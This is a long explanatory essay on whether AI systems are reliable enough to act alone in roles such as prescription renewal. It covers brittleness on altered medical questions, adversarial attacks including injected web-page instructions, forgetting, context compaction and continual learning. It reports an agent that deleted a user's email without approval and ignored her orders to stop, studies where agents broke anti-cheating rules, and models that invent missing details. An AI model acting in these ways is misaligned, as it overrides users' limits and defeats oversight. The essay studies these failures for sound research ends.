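Language models do very well on standard medical exams. According to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 scored 95.84% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Several groups have altered such questions to see how much these scores depend on familiar patterns.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions of those 68 questions. Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%, while Llama-3.3-70B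 fell from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of pattern matching, because the medical content of each question stayed the same. But the task did change, so the drop is weaker evidence of pattern matching than it looks.

A model can answer the original questions by picking the option it recognizes as right, but to answer the altered ones it has to rule out every diagnosis or treatment listed and choose "none of the other answers", which exam writers seldom make the correct option. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how much their scores would drop. The sample is also small, so the drop for DeepSeek-R1 could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 percentage points.

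In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version with 17 models and three sets of questions. The hardest set used complex real cases from the medical journal JAMA. When the correct answer was missing, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time and a wrong answer the other half. It chose that option only 25% of the time when it was reworded as "I don't know", and 20% of the time when it was reworded as "I need assistance".

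These results matter for delegation because Utah's rule that complicated cases must go to a physician works only if the software recognizes those cases and hands them over. A multiple-choice test is an imperfect guide to how a purpose-built system would behave, since developers can give such a system fixed rules for when to stop. But the tendency also appears in agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a survey of agent failures, describes a study in which models that lacked a required detail tended to invent a plausible one instead of asking for it.

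Guo and colleagues also report that larger models have a larger "humility deficit", which they define as the gap between how often a model picks the right answer when it is there and how often it rejects the wrong ones when it is not. A smaller deficit does not necessarily mean a better model. A model that guesses at random among four options scores 25% on both counts and has no deficit, while a model's deficit can grow because it improves faster at finding right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. The rejection rate itself should worry hospitals more. It was below chance for several models, including one with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

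Another approach is to change a case just enough that the right diagnosis changes too. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 5,383 pairs of cases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first patient's story but replaces the key clues with ones that point to a different disease. Leading models often diagnosed the first case correctly and then gave the same diagnosis for the second, despite high accuracy on the ordinary cases. GPT-5 missed the decisive clues altogether in over 35% of its errors. In the rest, it mentioned them but analyzed them too little or explained them away.

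This test avoids the main weakness of the "none of the other answers" design, because the correct answer is an ordinary diagnosis that the model can name. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% of them valid. But Chen and colleagues chose cases in which two diseases were nearly equally likely, so the failure rate on ordinary patients should be lower.

Newer models have the same problem. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on medical questions with and without misleading context. The misleading context lowered the models' average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Real patients and medical records sometimes give misleading information too, though presumably much less often than a test designed around it.

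### Model size, longer reasoning and resistance to attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger language models are harder to attack, as they should be if scale fixes brittleness. They used two families of models, the larger of which ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained the models on simple classification tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email, then used automated attacks that add a short string of text to the input. An attack counted as successful if it made a model misclassify something it had previously classified correctly.

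Size alone made models harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. When models had to judge whether a film review was positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words.

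Training against attacks worked much better. Developers call this adversarial training, and it replaces the earlier formula with

average over training cases of the largest Loss(f(t(x)), y) for any t in T

where T is a set of alterations that leave the right answer unchanged. In other words, the model trains on the worst version of each case that the developers can find. On several tasks, five rounds of this cut the attackers' success rate from over 90% to under 20%. The weakness of the method is that developers have to decide what goes into T, and an attacker can use something else. Howe and colleagues trained models against text added at the end of the input. Larger models could then also resist most attacks that inserted the text slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted text at the beginning.

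Howe and colleagues also found that, for every model size, the attacker gained when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power an attacker needs grows as the square root of what the defender uses for training. A defender who uses four times as much then forces the attacker to use only twice as much. But larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more computing power than defending it.

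Longer reasoning has produced more encouraging results. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI varied how long two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering.

The researchers gave the models mathematics problems along with a passage to ignore, and let an attacker write the passage. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero. The same happened when the attacker planted instructions in a web page the model was reading. The team had not trained the models against any of these attacks, so the improvement did not depend on predicting which attacks would occur.

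The benefit of more reasoning mostly disappeared when the rules were vague. If a request could serve either a harmful or a harmless purpose, attackers could usually find a wording that did not clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules rather than to a lack of robustness. They also had 40 people try to get o1-preview to break its content rules. The testers needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest reasoning setting and about 23 at the highest. This is an improvement, but a determined attacker can easily make 23 attempts.

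*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) confirmed that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, but found that it makes them less robust if attackers can see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning protected models against altered images less than adversarial training did.

The medical results are similarly mixed. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, reasoning models scored 86.8% on "bait-and-switch" questions, while other models scored 75.5%. But when Guo and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write out its reasoning step by step, its accuracy fell by 10 to 13 percentage points.

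### Does scale cure brittleness?

Scale should help a great deal with natural change and rare events. Broader training data makes unfamiliar cases familiar and weakens shortcuts, as it would with the mark on the X-rays. The remaining failures only have to be rare enough for the role.

Attacks are different because the attacker looks for whatever failures remain. A system that fails on one input in a million and handles 10,000 cases a day will fail about once every 100 days in ordinary use. If better training cuts the failure rate to one in a billion, it will fail about once every 270 years. But someone who finds one of the bad inputs can use it every day, so the average failure rate is almost useless for estimating the risk from attacks. Better training still makes the search harder, although not necessarily a thousand times harder, because attackers don't search at random and can learn where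 to look, as the Go adversaries did.

The likelihood of an attack therefore depends on the resources it requires and what the attacker stands to gain. Far more people would benefit from fooling software that prescribes opioids than from making a car brake for no reason, so Utah's decision to exclude controlled substances removes one of the main reasons to attack its pilot. An agent that reads email and can move money is a much more attractive target, and so is a weapon, because an enemy may spend heavily on fooling it.

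It is therefore plausible that scale cures brittleness in roles where nobody is trying to make the system fail. When someone is attacking the system, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that longer reasoning and training against attacks make attacks harder to carry out. That may be enough for some roles, but a developer cannot show that it is by pointing to a lower average error rate.

### How people compare

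People also fail when a problem looks familiar but isn't. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a habit that has worked before stops someone from seeing a better solution. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 medical questions written to provoke this effect. One describes a patient who was born without a brain and takes a blood thinner, which would normally suggest a risk of bleeding in the brain.

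 Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models of late 2024 scored between 48% and 52%.

On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians gave a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20, compared with the physicians' 36%. Questions that most physicians get wrong are poor evidence of brittleness, so the other 80, on which the physicians averaged 73%, are better evidence.

In Go, people have a clearer advantage. A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a simple explanation and apply the lesson to rings of any shape. KataGo needed many practice games to resist one version of the attack, and then lost to the next one.

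Still, the Go experiments tested KataGo harder than any person has been tested. Nobody can play an unchanging grandmaster over and over until a weakness turns up, so people may have equally strange blind spots that no one has found. But a person who falls for a trick may be wary the next time, and a colleague might not have fallen for it at all, whereas every copy of an AI model has the same weakness until its developers fix it. That can take a long time. KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack in December 2022, and the version they had in May 2024 still lost to a new variant of the attack.

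## Forgetting, in training and on the job

Developers usually fix a weakness like KataGo's by training the system further, but this can damage skills it already has, which is catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense. People also use "forgetting" to describe an agent losing an instruction partway through a long task, or a deployed model keeping nothing from one job to the next. Training methods that protect old skills would not prevent an agent from losing an instruction, because that can happen without any new training.

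### How new training overwrites old skills

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to single-digit numbers, and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it rapidly forgot how to add one. A network stores all its skills in the same weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. When the training examples only involve adding two, training adjusts each weight to reduce the error on those examples, regardless of the effect on adding one.

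Mixing old examples with the new ones means that training again accounts for errors on the old ones, which is why Tariq's group did this with deepfakes. But this requires someone to keep the old data, and a hospital that adapts a commercial model to its own records has no access to most of the text the developer trained it on.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, protected the weights instead. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, first trains a network on task A and records its weights, θ*. During training on task B, it then minimizes

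L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value after task A. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the error on task A rises as that weight moves away from its old value. λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The added term works like a set of springs pulling the weights back, with the stiffest springs on the weights that task A needs most.

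A simple example is a network with one weight, w, that does task A best at w = 1 and task B best at w = 3. Its error on B is ½(w − 3)², so ordinary training on B moves w to 3 and ruins A. Adding a penalty of ½λF(w − 1)² keeps w closer to 1. The sum of the error and the penalty is lowest at w = 2 when λF is 1, and at w = 1.2 when λF is 9. The larger penalty protects A but leaves B mostly unlearned.

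A network with only one weight has to compromise when two tasks need different values, but a network with two weights may be able to do both tasks well. Suppose both weights start at 1, task A depends only on the first, and task B needs them to add up to 4. Ordinary training on B raises both to 2, which damages A. Elastic weight consolidation holds the first at 1 and raises the second to 3, so the network does both tasks perfectly. Large networks have so many weights that a solution to the new task probably lies close to the old one, and the method relies on this.

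Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on images of handwritten digits, creating each new task by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network lost the earlier tasks. Holding every weight equally close to its old value preserved much of the first task but left too little freedom to learn the next. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play. Under ordinary training, the total across all ten games never reached 1. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned several games, though it had other help, including a few parameters reserved for each game.

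### Forgetting in large language models

Modern language models are trained in several stages, such as on general text, then on examples of good answers, then by trial and reward. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this sequence would fail if each stage badly damaged what the model learned in the one before. It attributes much of the sequence's success to scale, because the changes needed for different tasks overlap less in wider networks.

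Forgetting is still a problem, though. The 2026 survey *Continual Learning in Transition* describes research in which repeated fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) eroded a model's knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. The damage grew with model size between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the opposite of what the essay would suggest. The best current models are much larger, so the trend may not hold for them. Part of the measured loss is "spurious", meaning the model keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the old task. Freezing the network's bottom layers largely prevents this spurious forgetting.

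How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training a language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, then testing older skills. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them, most severely after the mathematics training.

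A simplified version of one of their experiments shows why. A model sees an even digit and may answer with any even digit. At first it answers "2" 60% of the time, "4" 20% of the time, and an odd digit 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards "2" and "4" equally, so the model tends toward 75% "2" and 25% "4", the same ratio as before. Supervised examples that always give "4" push it to 100% "4". Both methods reach perfect accuracy, but the supervised examples change the model far more than the task required.

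Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the chances that the old and new models give answer y, and the sum covers every possible answer. The sum is zero if the two models behave identically. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. In the digit experiment, the distance that the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%, even when the researchers gave more importance to the weights that were important for the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does.

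When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised answers that kept the divergence from the original model as small as possible, the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original model apparently protects old skills, and reinforcement learning does that by default. The researchers could not explain why a larger divergence does more damage, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters.

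*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced forgetting to a network's last layer, which scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The damage is in the weights for tokens missing from the new training data. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient (the signal for how to change the weight) plus a small constant, so even a weight with a tiny gradient can take a full-sized step. Raising the constant for the last layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in every setting where training was stable, in models of up to 12 billion parameters, without hurting performance on the new task. Doing this and adding old examples removed 80% of the forgetting in a test with Korean text.

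Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. That works for small changes but couldn't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

Overwriting is therefore a smaller problem than it was, and developers may catch what remains before release. A company that updates its prescription software can run the new version on old cases and keep the previous version if the results are worse. The danger is that a model loses skills nobody thinks to retest. Fine-tuning on heart patients might make it forget some of what it knew about drugs in pregnancy, and a test on more heart patients would not reveal the loss.

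### Instructions lost during a task

An agent's instructions for a particular job are usually stored as text in its context window rather than in its weights, along with what the agent has read, written and done so far. A long task can produce more text than the window holds, so most agent software uses compaction. When the window is nearly full, typically at 90% to 95%, the software has a model summarize the work so far and discards the original text, and the agent continues from the summary. An instruction that the summary leaves out no longer has any effect.

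Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, blamed compaction for an accident in February 2026. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, she said she had told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost the instruction in the process. It then began deleting email. A screenshot shows her typing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

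Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Fortune (2026) quotes a professor saying it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also uncertain. Yue also said she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and might have missed something. The loss of her first instruction cannot explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, because she sent those while it was already deleting.

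An experiment makes her explanation more plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They asked the agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told, compacted its context at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) in which the compaction summary had omitted the instruction, and in two of the 25 (8%) in which the summary had kept it.

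When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. One likely reason is that a summary can also misdescribe the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional email and spam.

In a wider set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. More survived when the text was shorter, with about 90% kept in one type of task when the software compacted 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000. Most of the models that wrote these summaries were fairly small, but the larger GPT-5.3-Codex also did badly in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In that study, agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating, one of which was to stay off the internet. Although the models were explicitly asked to include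 constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The losses also build up, because each summary draws on the last one and nothing restores a missing rule. Across the models, the first summary lacked about one rule and the tenth lacked about two.

Compaction did much less harm to the work itself. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same whether the software compacted early or late, although GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one of the three benchmarks when compaction was frequent. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. They found the same pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users, where the summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of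 those about what to leave alone.

This fault is awkward in a high-stakes role because the agent keeps working competently after it has lost the limits on what it may do, so a benchmark that scores only the finished work will not reveal it. A lost rule doesn't always lead to a violation, and in Salle and colleagues' experiments the cheating began before the first compaction. But the risk grows with autonomy, because an agent acting alone has nobody to remind it of its rules. A person who approves every deletion will notice when the agent starts proposing things it was told not to do.

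The fault also looks fixable. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the user's standing instructions and attach them to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of the instructions. For the most serious prohibitions, it is safer not to rely on text at all. If Yue's email account had blocked every deletion that she had not confirmed on her phone, the contents of the summary would not have mattered.

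### What longer context windows can do

A larger context window postpones compaction, and several models now accept a million tokens, but they don't use all of that text equally well. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Raising the maximum input length from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered overall scores by 24% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, at 8.5%.

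Part of the average drop comes from models with smaller context windows, because the test cut the middle out of any input that did not fit. But Gemini 3.1 Pro has a million-token window, and its score for retrieving particular pieces of text also fell, from 85 to 50. Its score for learning from examples in the text stayed at about 98, so a model can do well on one long-input task and badly on another.

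After finding the right passages, a model often has to work out what they mean together. Suppose a patient's record says that a doctor started a drug in March, doubled the dose in May and stopped it in June. A search for the drug's name finds all three entries, but software that renews prescriptions has to work out that the patient no longer takes it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) calls this state tracking. In one of its tests, a model has to follow balls hidden under cups through a long series of swaps. Others involve piles of coins and a list of market orders.

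Leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were nearly perfect at finding facts in inputs of about half a million tokens, but on the problems about cups, coins and orders they often did no better than a simple guessing strategy. Yen and colleagues had told the models not to use code for these problems. An agent that can write a short program could track the cups easily. Code would help less with a medical record, because someone has to read each entry to decide whether it changes the treatment.

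### The dispute over continual learning

A pharmacist gets better at checking prescriptions over a year on the job, but a deployed language model normally doesn't improve with experience, because its developer freezes its weights before release. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading notes from a separate database.

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and did not expect anyone to solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed a few months later. Amodei was more hopeful. Transformer quotes him saying in August that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

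Douglas's forecast is hard to score because "satisfying" could mean several things. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. That may satisfy someone who only wants an agent to do better on its tenth attempt than on its first. But writing notes does not change the model's weights, so it does not fulfill the forecast if solving the problem means that a deployed model keeps adding skills to its weights without losing old ones.

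Two designs from researchers at Google change how a model updates its weights. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising. Hope, a later design, has layers that update at different speeds, so that the slower ones can keep older knowledge. In one test, a model had to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A version with three such layers did almost as well as if it had learned only one of them.

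These models were small. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion parameters, though the researchers also fitted some of its layers to an existing model with 8 billion. The essay is optimistic that such methods will scale, but points out that AI companies save money by serving many customers from one copy of a model, which would be harder if each customer's copy had different weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the newer design probably just makes models "forget a little bit less".

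A system that learns for years also has to avoid loss of plasticity, the reverse of forgetting, in which old training makes it harder to learn anything new. Common training techniques reduce this loss, but preventing both problems would not give a model the human ability to learn a new subject faster by using what it already knows. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this ability as the weakest point of current language models.

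### Notes in place of learning

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a model can learn on the job without changes to its weights. After each job, the model would write a few short reminders that stay in its context window, and detailed documentation to look up when necessary. A million-token window with half reserved for the current job leaves 500,000 tokens for reminders. At ten jobs a day and 1,000 tokens a job, that space lasts 50 days; at a tenth of that rate, it lasts more than a year. By then a newer model can take over the notes and compress them.

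This could work well for facts and rules. After deleting Yue's email, OpenClaw saved a rule to its memory requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting, according to Windows Central. The rule will help only if the software loads it at the right moment and later summaries keep it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* itself observes that writing such notes is much the same task as compaction, so a model that omits prohibitions from its summaries may omit them from its notes too.

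Skills are harder to write down. An experienced pharmacist may notice that a request is odd before being able to say why. A model could instead learn the pattern by reading thousands of past cases. Yen and colleagues tested this ability with tasks such as predicting a chess player's next move from a long record of earlier games. Some models improved at moderate lengths, but most failed to use the additional examples, and performance declined on the longest inputs. In a market-forecasting task, GPT-OSS-120B inferred from two examples that the answer was always the last number in a list and ignored the rest of the evidence.

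Notes and long contexts can give an AI system some of what a person learns on the job, mainly what that person could have written down.

### Frozen and changing systems under approval

A system can act alone safely without learning on the job. Software that renews prescriptions for a fixed list of drugs may need no new skills for months, and its developer can update its rules when medical advice changes. Patel complains that models without continual learning cannot do all the work that people do. This mostly limits their usefulness, and therefore their adoption.

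Freezing a model's weights helps with safety because patients get the same model that the regulator approved. But the model's surroundings and the notes it keeps can still change. An agent with 50 days of notes may act quite differently from the agent that passed the tests, even though the weights are identical. Anyone who approves such a system has to decide whether the notes are part of it.

The main safety drawback of freezing a system is that it repeats an error until someone notices and corrects it. A system that learns continually might correct the error itself, but it can change faster than it can be approved. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if models keep learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". If a hospital needs two weeks to test a system that updates itself every night, the results will be for a version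 that is 14 updates out of date. Users may also teach the system the wrong lesson. If patients complain whenever it refuses a renewal, it may learn to refuse less often.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical software to change within limits. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to an authorized device. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes and how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company may make those changes without applying again. Other significant changes still need a new review.

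Such a plan would suit a company that wants to retrain its pneumonia detector every few months for new X-ray machines. The company can name the kinds of machine and commit to a minimum accuracy on both new and old images. Testing on the old images would catch some cases where retraining overwrote what the detector had learned before.

A plan is much harder to write for a system that learns from its daily work, because the company cannot describe the changes in advance. If each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, the copies will also become different from one another, and the company will learn little about the others by testing one. The company could instead collect the lessons from all the hospitals, train a new version privately, and release it only after testing. Patients would wait longer for each improvement but would not be exposed to untested versions.

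## Reasoning and judgment

A prescription system that keeps all its skills and instructions can still reason badly about a patient. Of the faults in premise 1, bad reasoning has changed most since 2021. That year, the model Hendrycks's team trained solved about 5% of high-school math competition problems. FrontierMath, a later benchmark, uses problems that take experts hours or days. The best systems went from solving about 10% of them to about 25% during 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. By late 2026, AI was helping to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than a century.

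### From exam questions to open problems

The most famous of these is the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum of 1/n^s over all positive whole numbers n and which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from its zeros at the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a simple estimate. If Riemann was right, the difference is never much larger than the square root of x.

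Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

If Claude made one uncorrected error per million lines, a proof of the original length would have about a one in 36 million chance of containing no mistakes. But Claude did not need to write every line correctly the first time, because it could try again when Lean rejected a faulty step.

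A smaller result from 2025 shows how repeated attempts can produce something new. In Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve, language models write many variants of a program, a separate evaluator scores them, and the next round starts from the best ones. AlphaEvolve used this process to look for faster ways to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and the record for methods that also work on larger grids had been 49 since Volker Strassen's work in 1969. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48, and anyone can confirm it by multiplying out the formulas.

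Neither result was available to copy, so it is hard to argue that these systems only repeat what they have read. But both results are evidence of capability, and premise 2 is about reliability. AlphaEvolve could discard thousands of bad programs to get one good one, but software that renews prescriptions has to be right about each patient the first time.

### Apple's puzzles

The last prominent general argument that reasoning models break down was *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N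 − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on the hardest ones both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which scores fell to zero, the reasoning models started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

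Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude as a coauthor. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so every model was bound to fail them. The longest Hanoi solutions would not fit in the output the researchers allowed. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that generated the moves for a 15-disk tower. He later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. The output limit also explains only part of the result, because models were already failing at around ten disks, where the 1,023-move solution fits easily.

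*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, confirmed only some of the original findings. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. But once the researchers removed the river-crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travelers.

Compounding errors would also produce a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself will solve the Tower of Hanoi 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% of the time with 10, and 2% of the time with 12, even though it is equally good at choosing each move. Compounding errors cannot explain everything that Apple's researchers saw, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct Hanoi moves in a row but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle. The researchers suspected that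 it had seen few examples of the larger river crossings, which would make this a case of brittleness.

Events in 2026 refuted the Apple argument as a general claim about AI systems, because a system that had to stop reasoning after a thousand steps could not have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A narrower version has held up better, since recent models working without code still often failed Yen and colleagues' tests with cups and coins.

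Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, attributes much of the recent advance to tools such as code interpreters and verifiers rather than to larger models (*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, May 2026). A hospital doesn't need to care which part of a system gets the answer right, but if Marcus is right, progress should be slower on tasks where a verifier has nothing to check.

### Why mathematics and code improved first

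Training favors checkable problems too. Developers improve reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning, the method of trial and reward. In a common version, a model attempts the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes attempt i more or less likely in proportion to

A_i = r_i − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward for that problem. If 2 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.125. Each right attempt gets a strong push upward (0.875) and each wrong one a slight push downward (−0.125). If all 16 are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

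The method therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve and an easy way to tell when it has. Mathematics and programming offer both. A computer can compare a number with the known answer, or run a program against a set of tests, millions of times. Bengio and colleagues note that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that the three measures on which progress sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to verify.

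When no program can check whether an answer is good, developers can ask people to choose the better of two. If the raters choose correctly 75% of the time, the better answer's average advantage is half what a perfect checker would give it (0.75 − 0.25), and training needs roughly four times as many comparisons as it would with a perfect checker to teach the model the same thing. If they are right only 55% of the time, it needs about a hundred times as many. Random mistakes average out, but if raters consistently prefer confident answers, more training just makes the model sound more confident.

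Slow results also make decisions hard to evaluate. A software test takes seconds, but a hospital may wait five years to learn whether a treatment policy was wise, and by then new drugs and different patients will have affected the outcome too. The hospital also sees only the results of what it did, so if a doctor decides against a drug, no record will show how that patient would have done on it.

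Judgment may still be trainable. Developers can build simulators, have experts write detailed marking schemes, or split a vague task into parts that a program can check. They may not need to if skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work, as Amodei expects. AI research is a good place to look for this transfer because it combines programming with decisions about which questions are worth asking.

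### Tests of research judgment

METR's time-horizon tasks were mostly unsuited to testing judgment because they were scored automatically. In the list that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026 included tasks that depend more on judgment. One asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Another asked models to score philosophical arguments.

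Models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to a November 2026 Newsroom America article summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review. The article also says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level at this task that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings could both be true if a design can pass the bar without being good enough for METR to use. If so, the models are improving quickly at designing evaluations but are not yet good at it.

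Epoch AI tested judgment over a whole research project, as described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. Each had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

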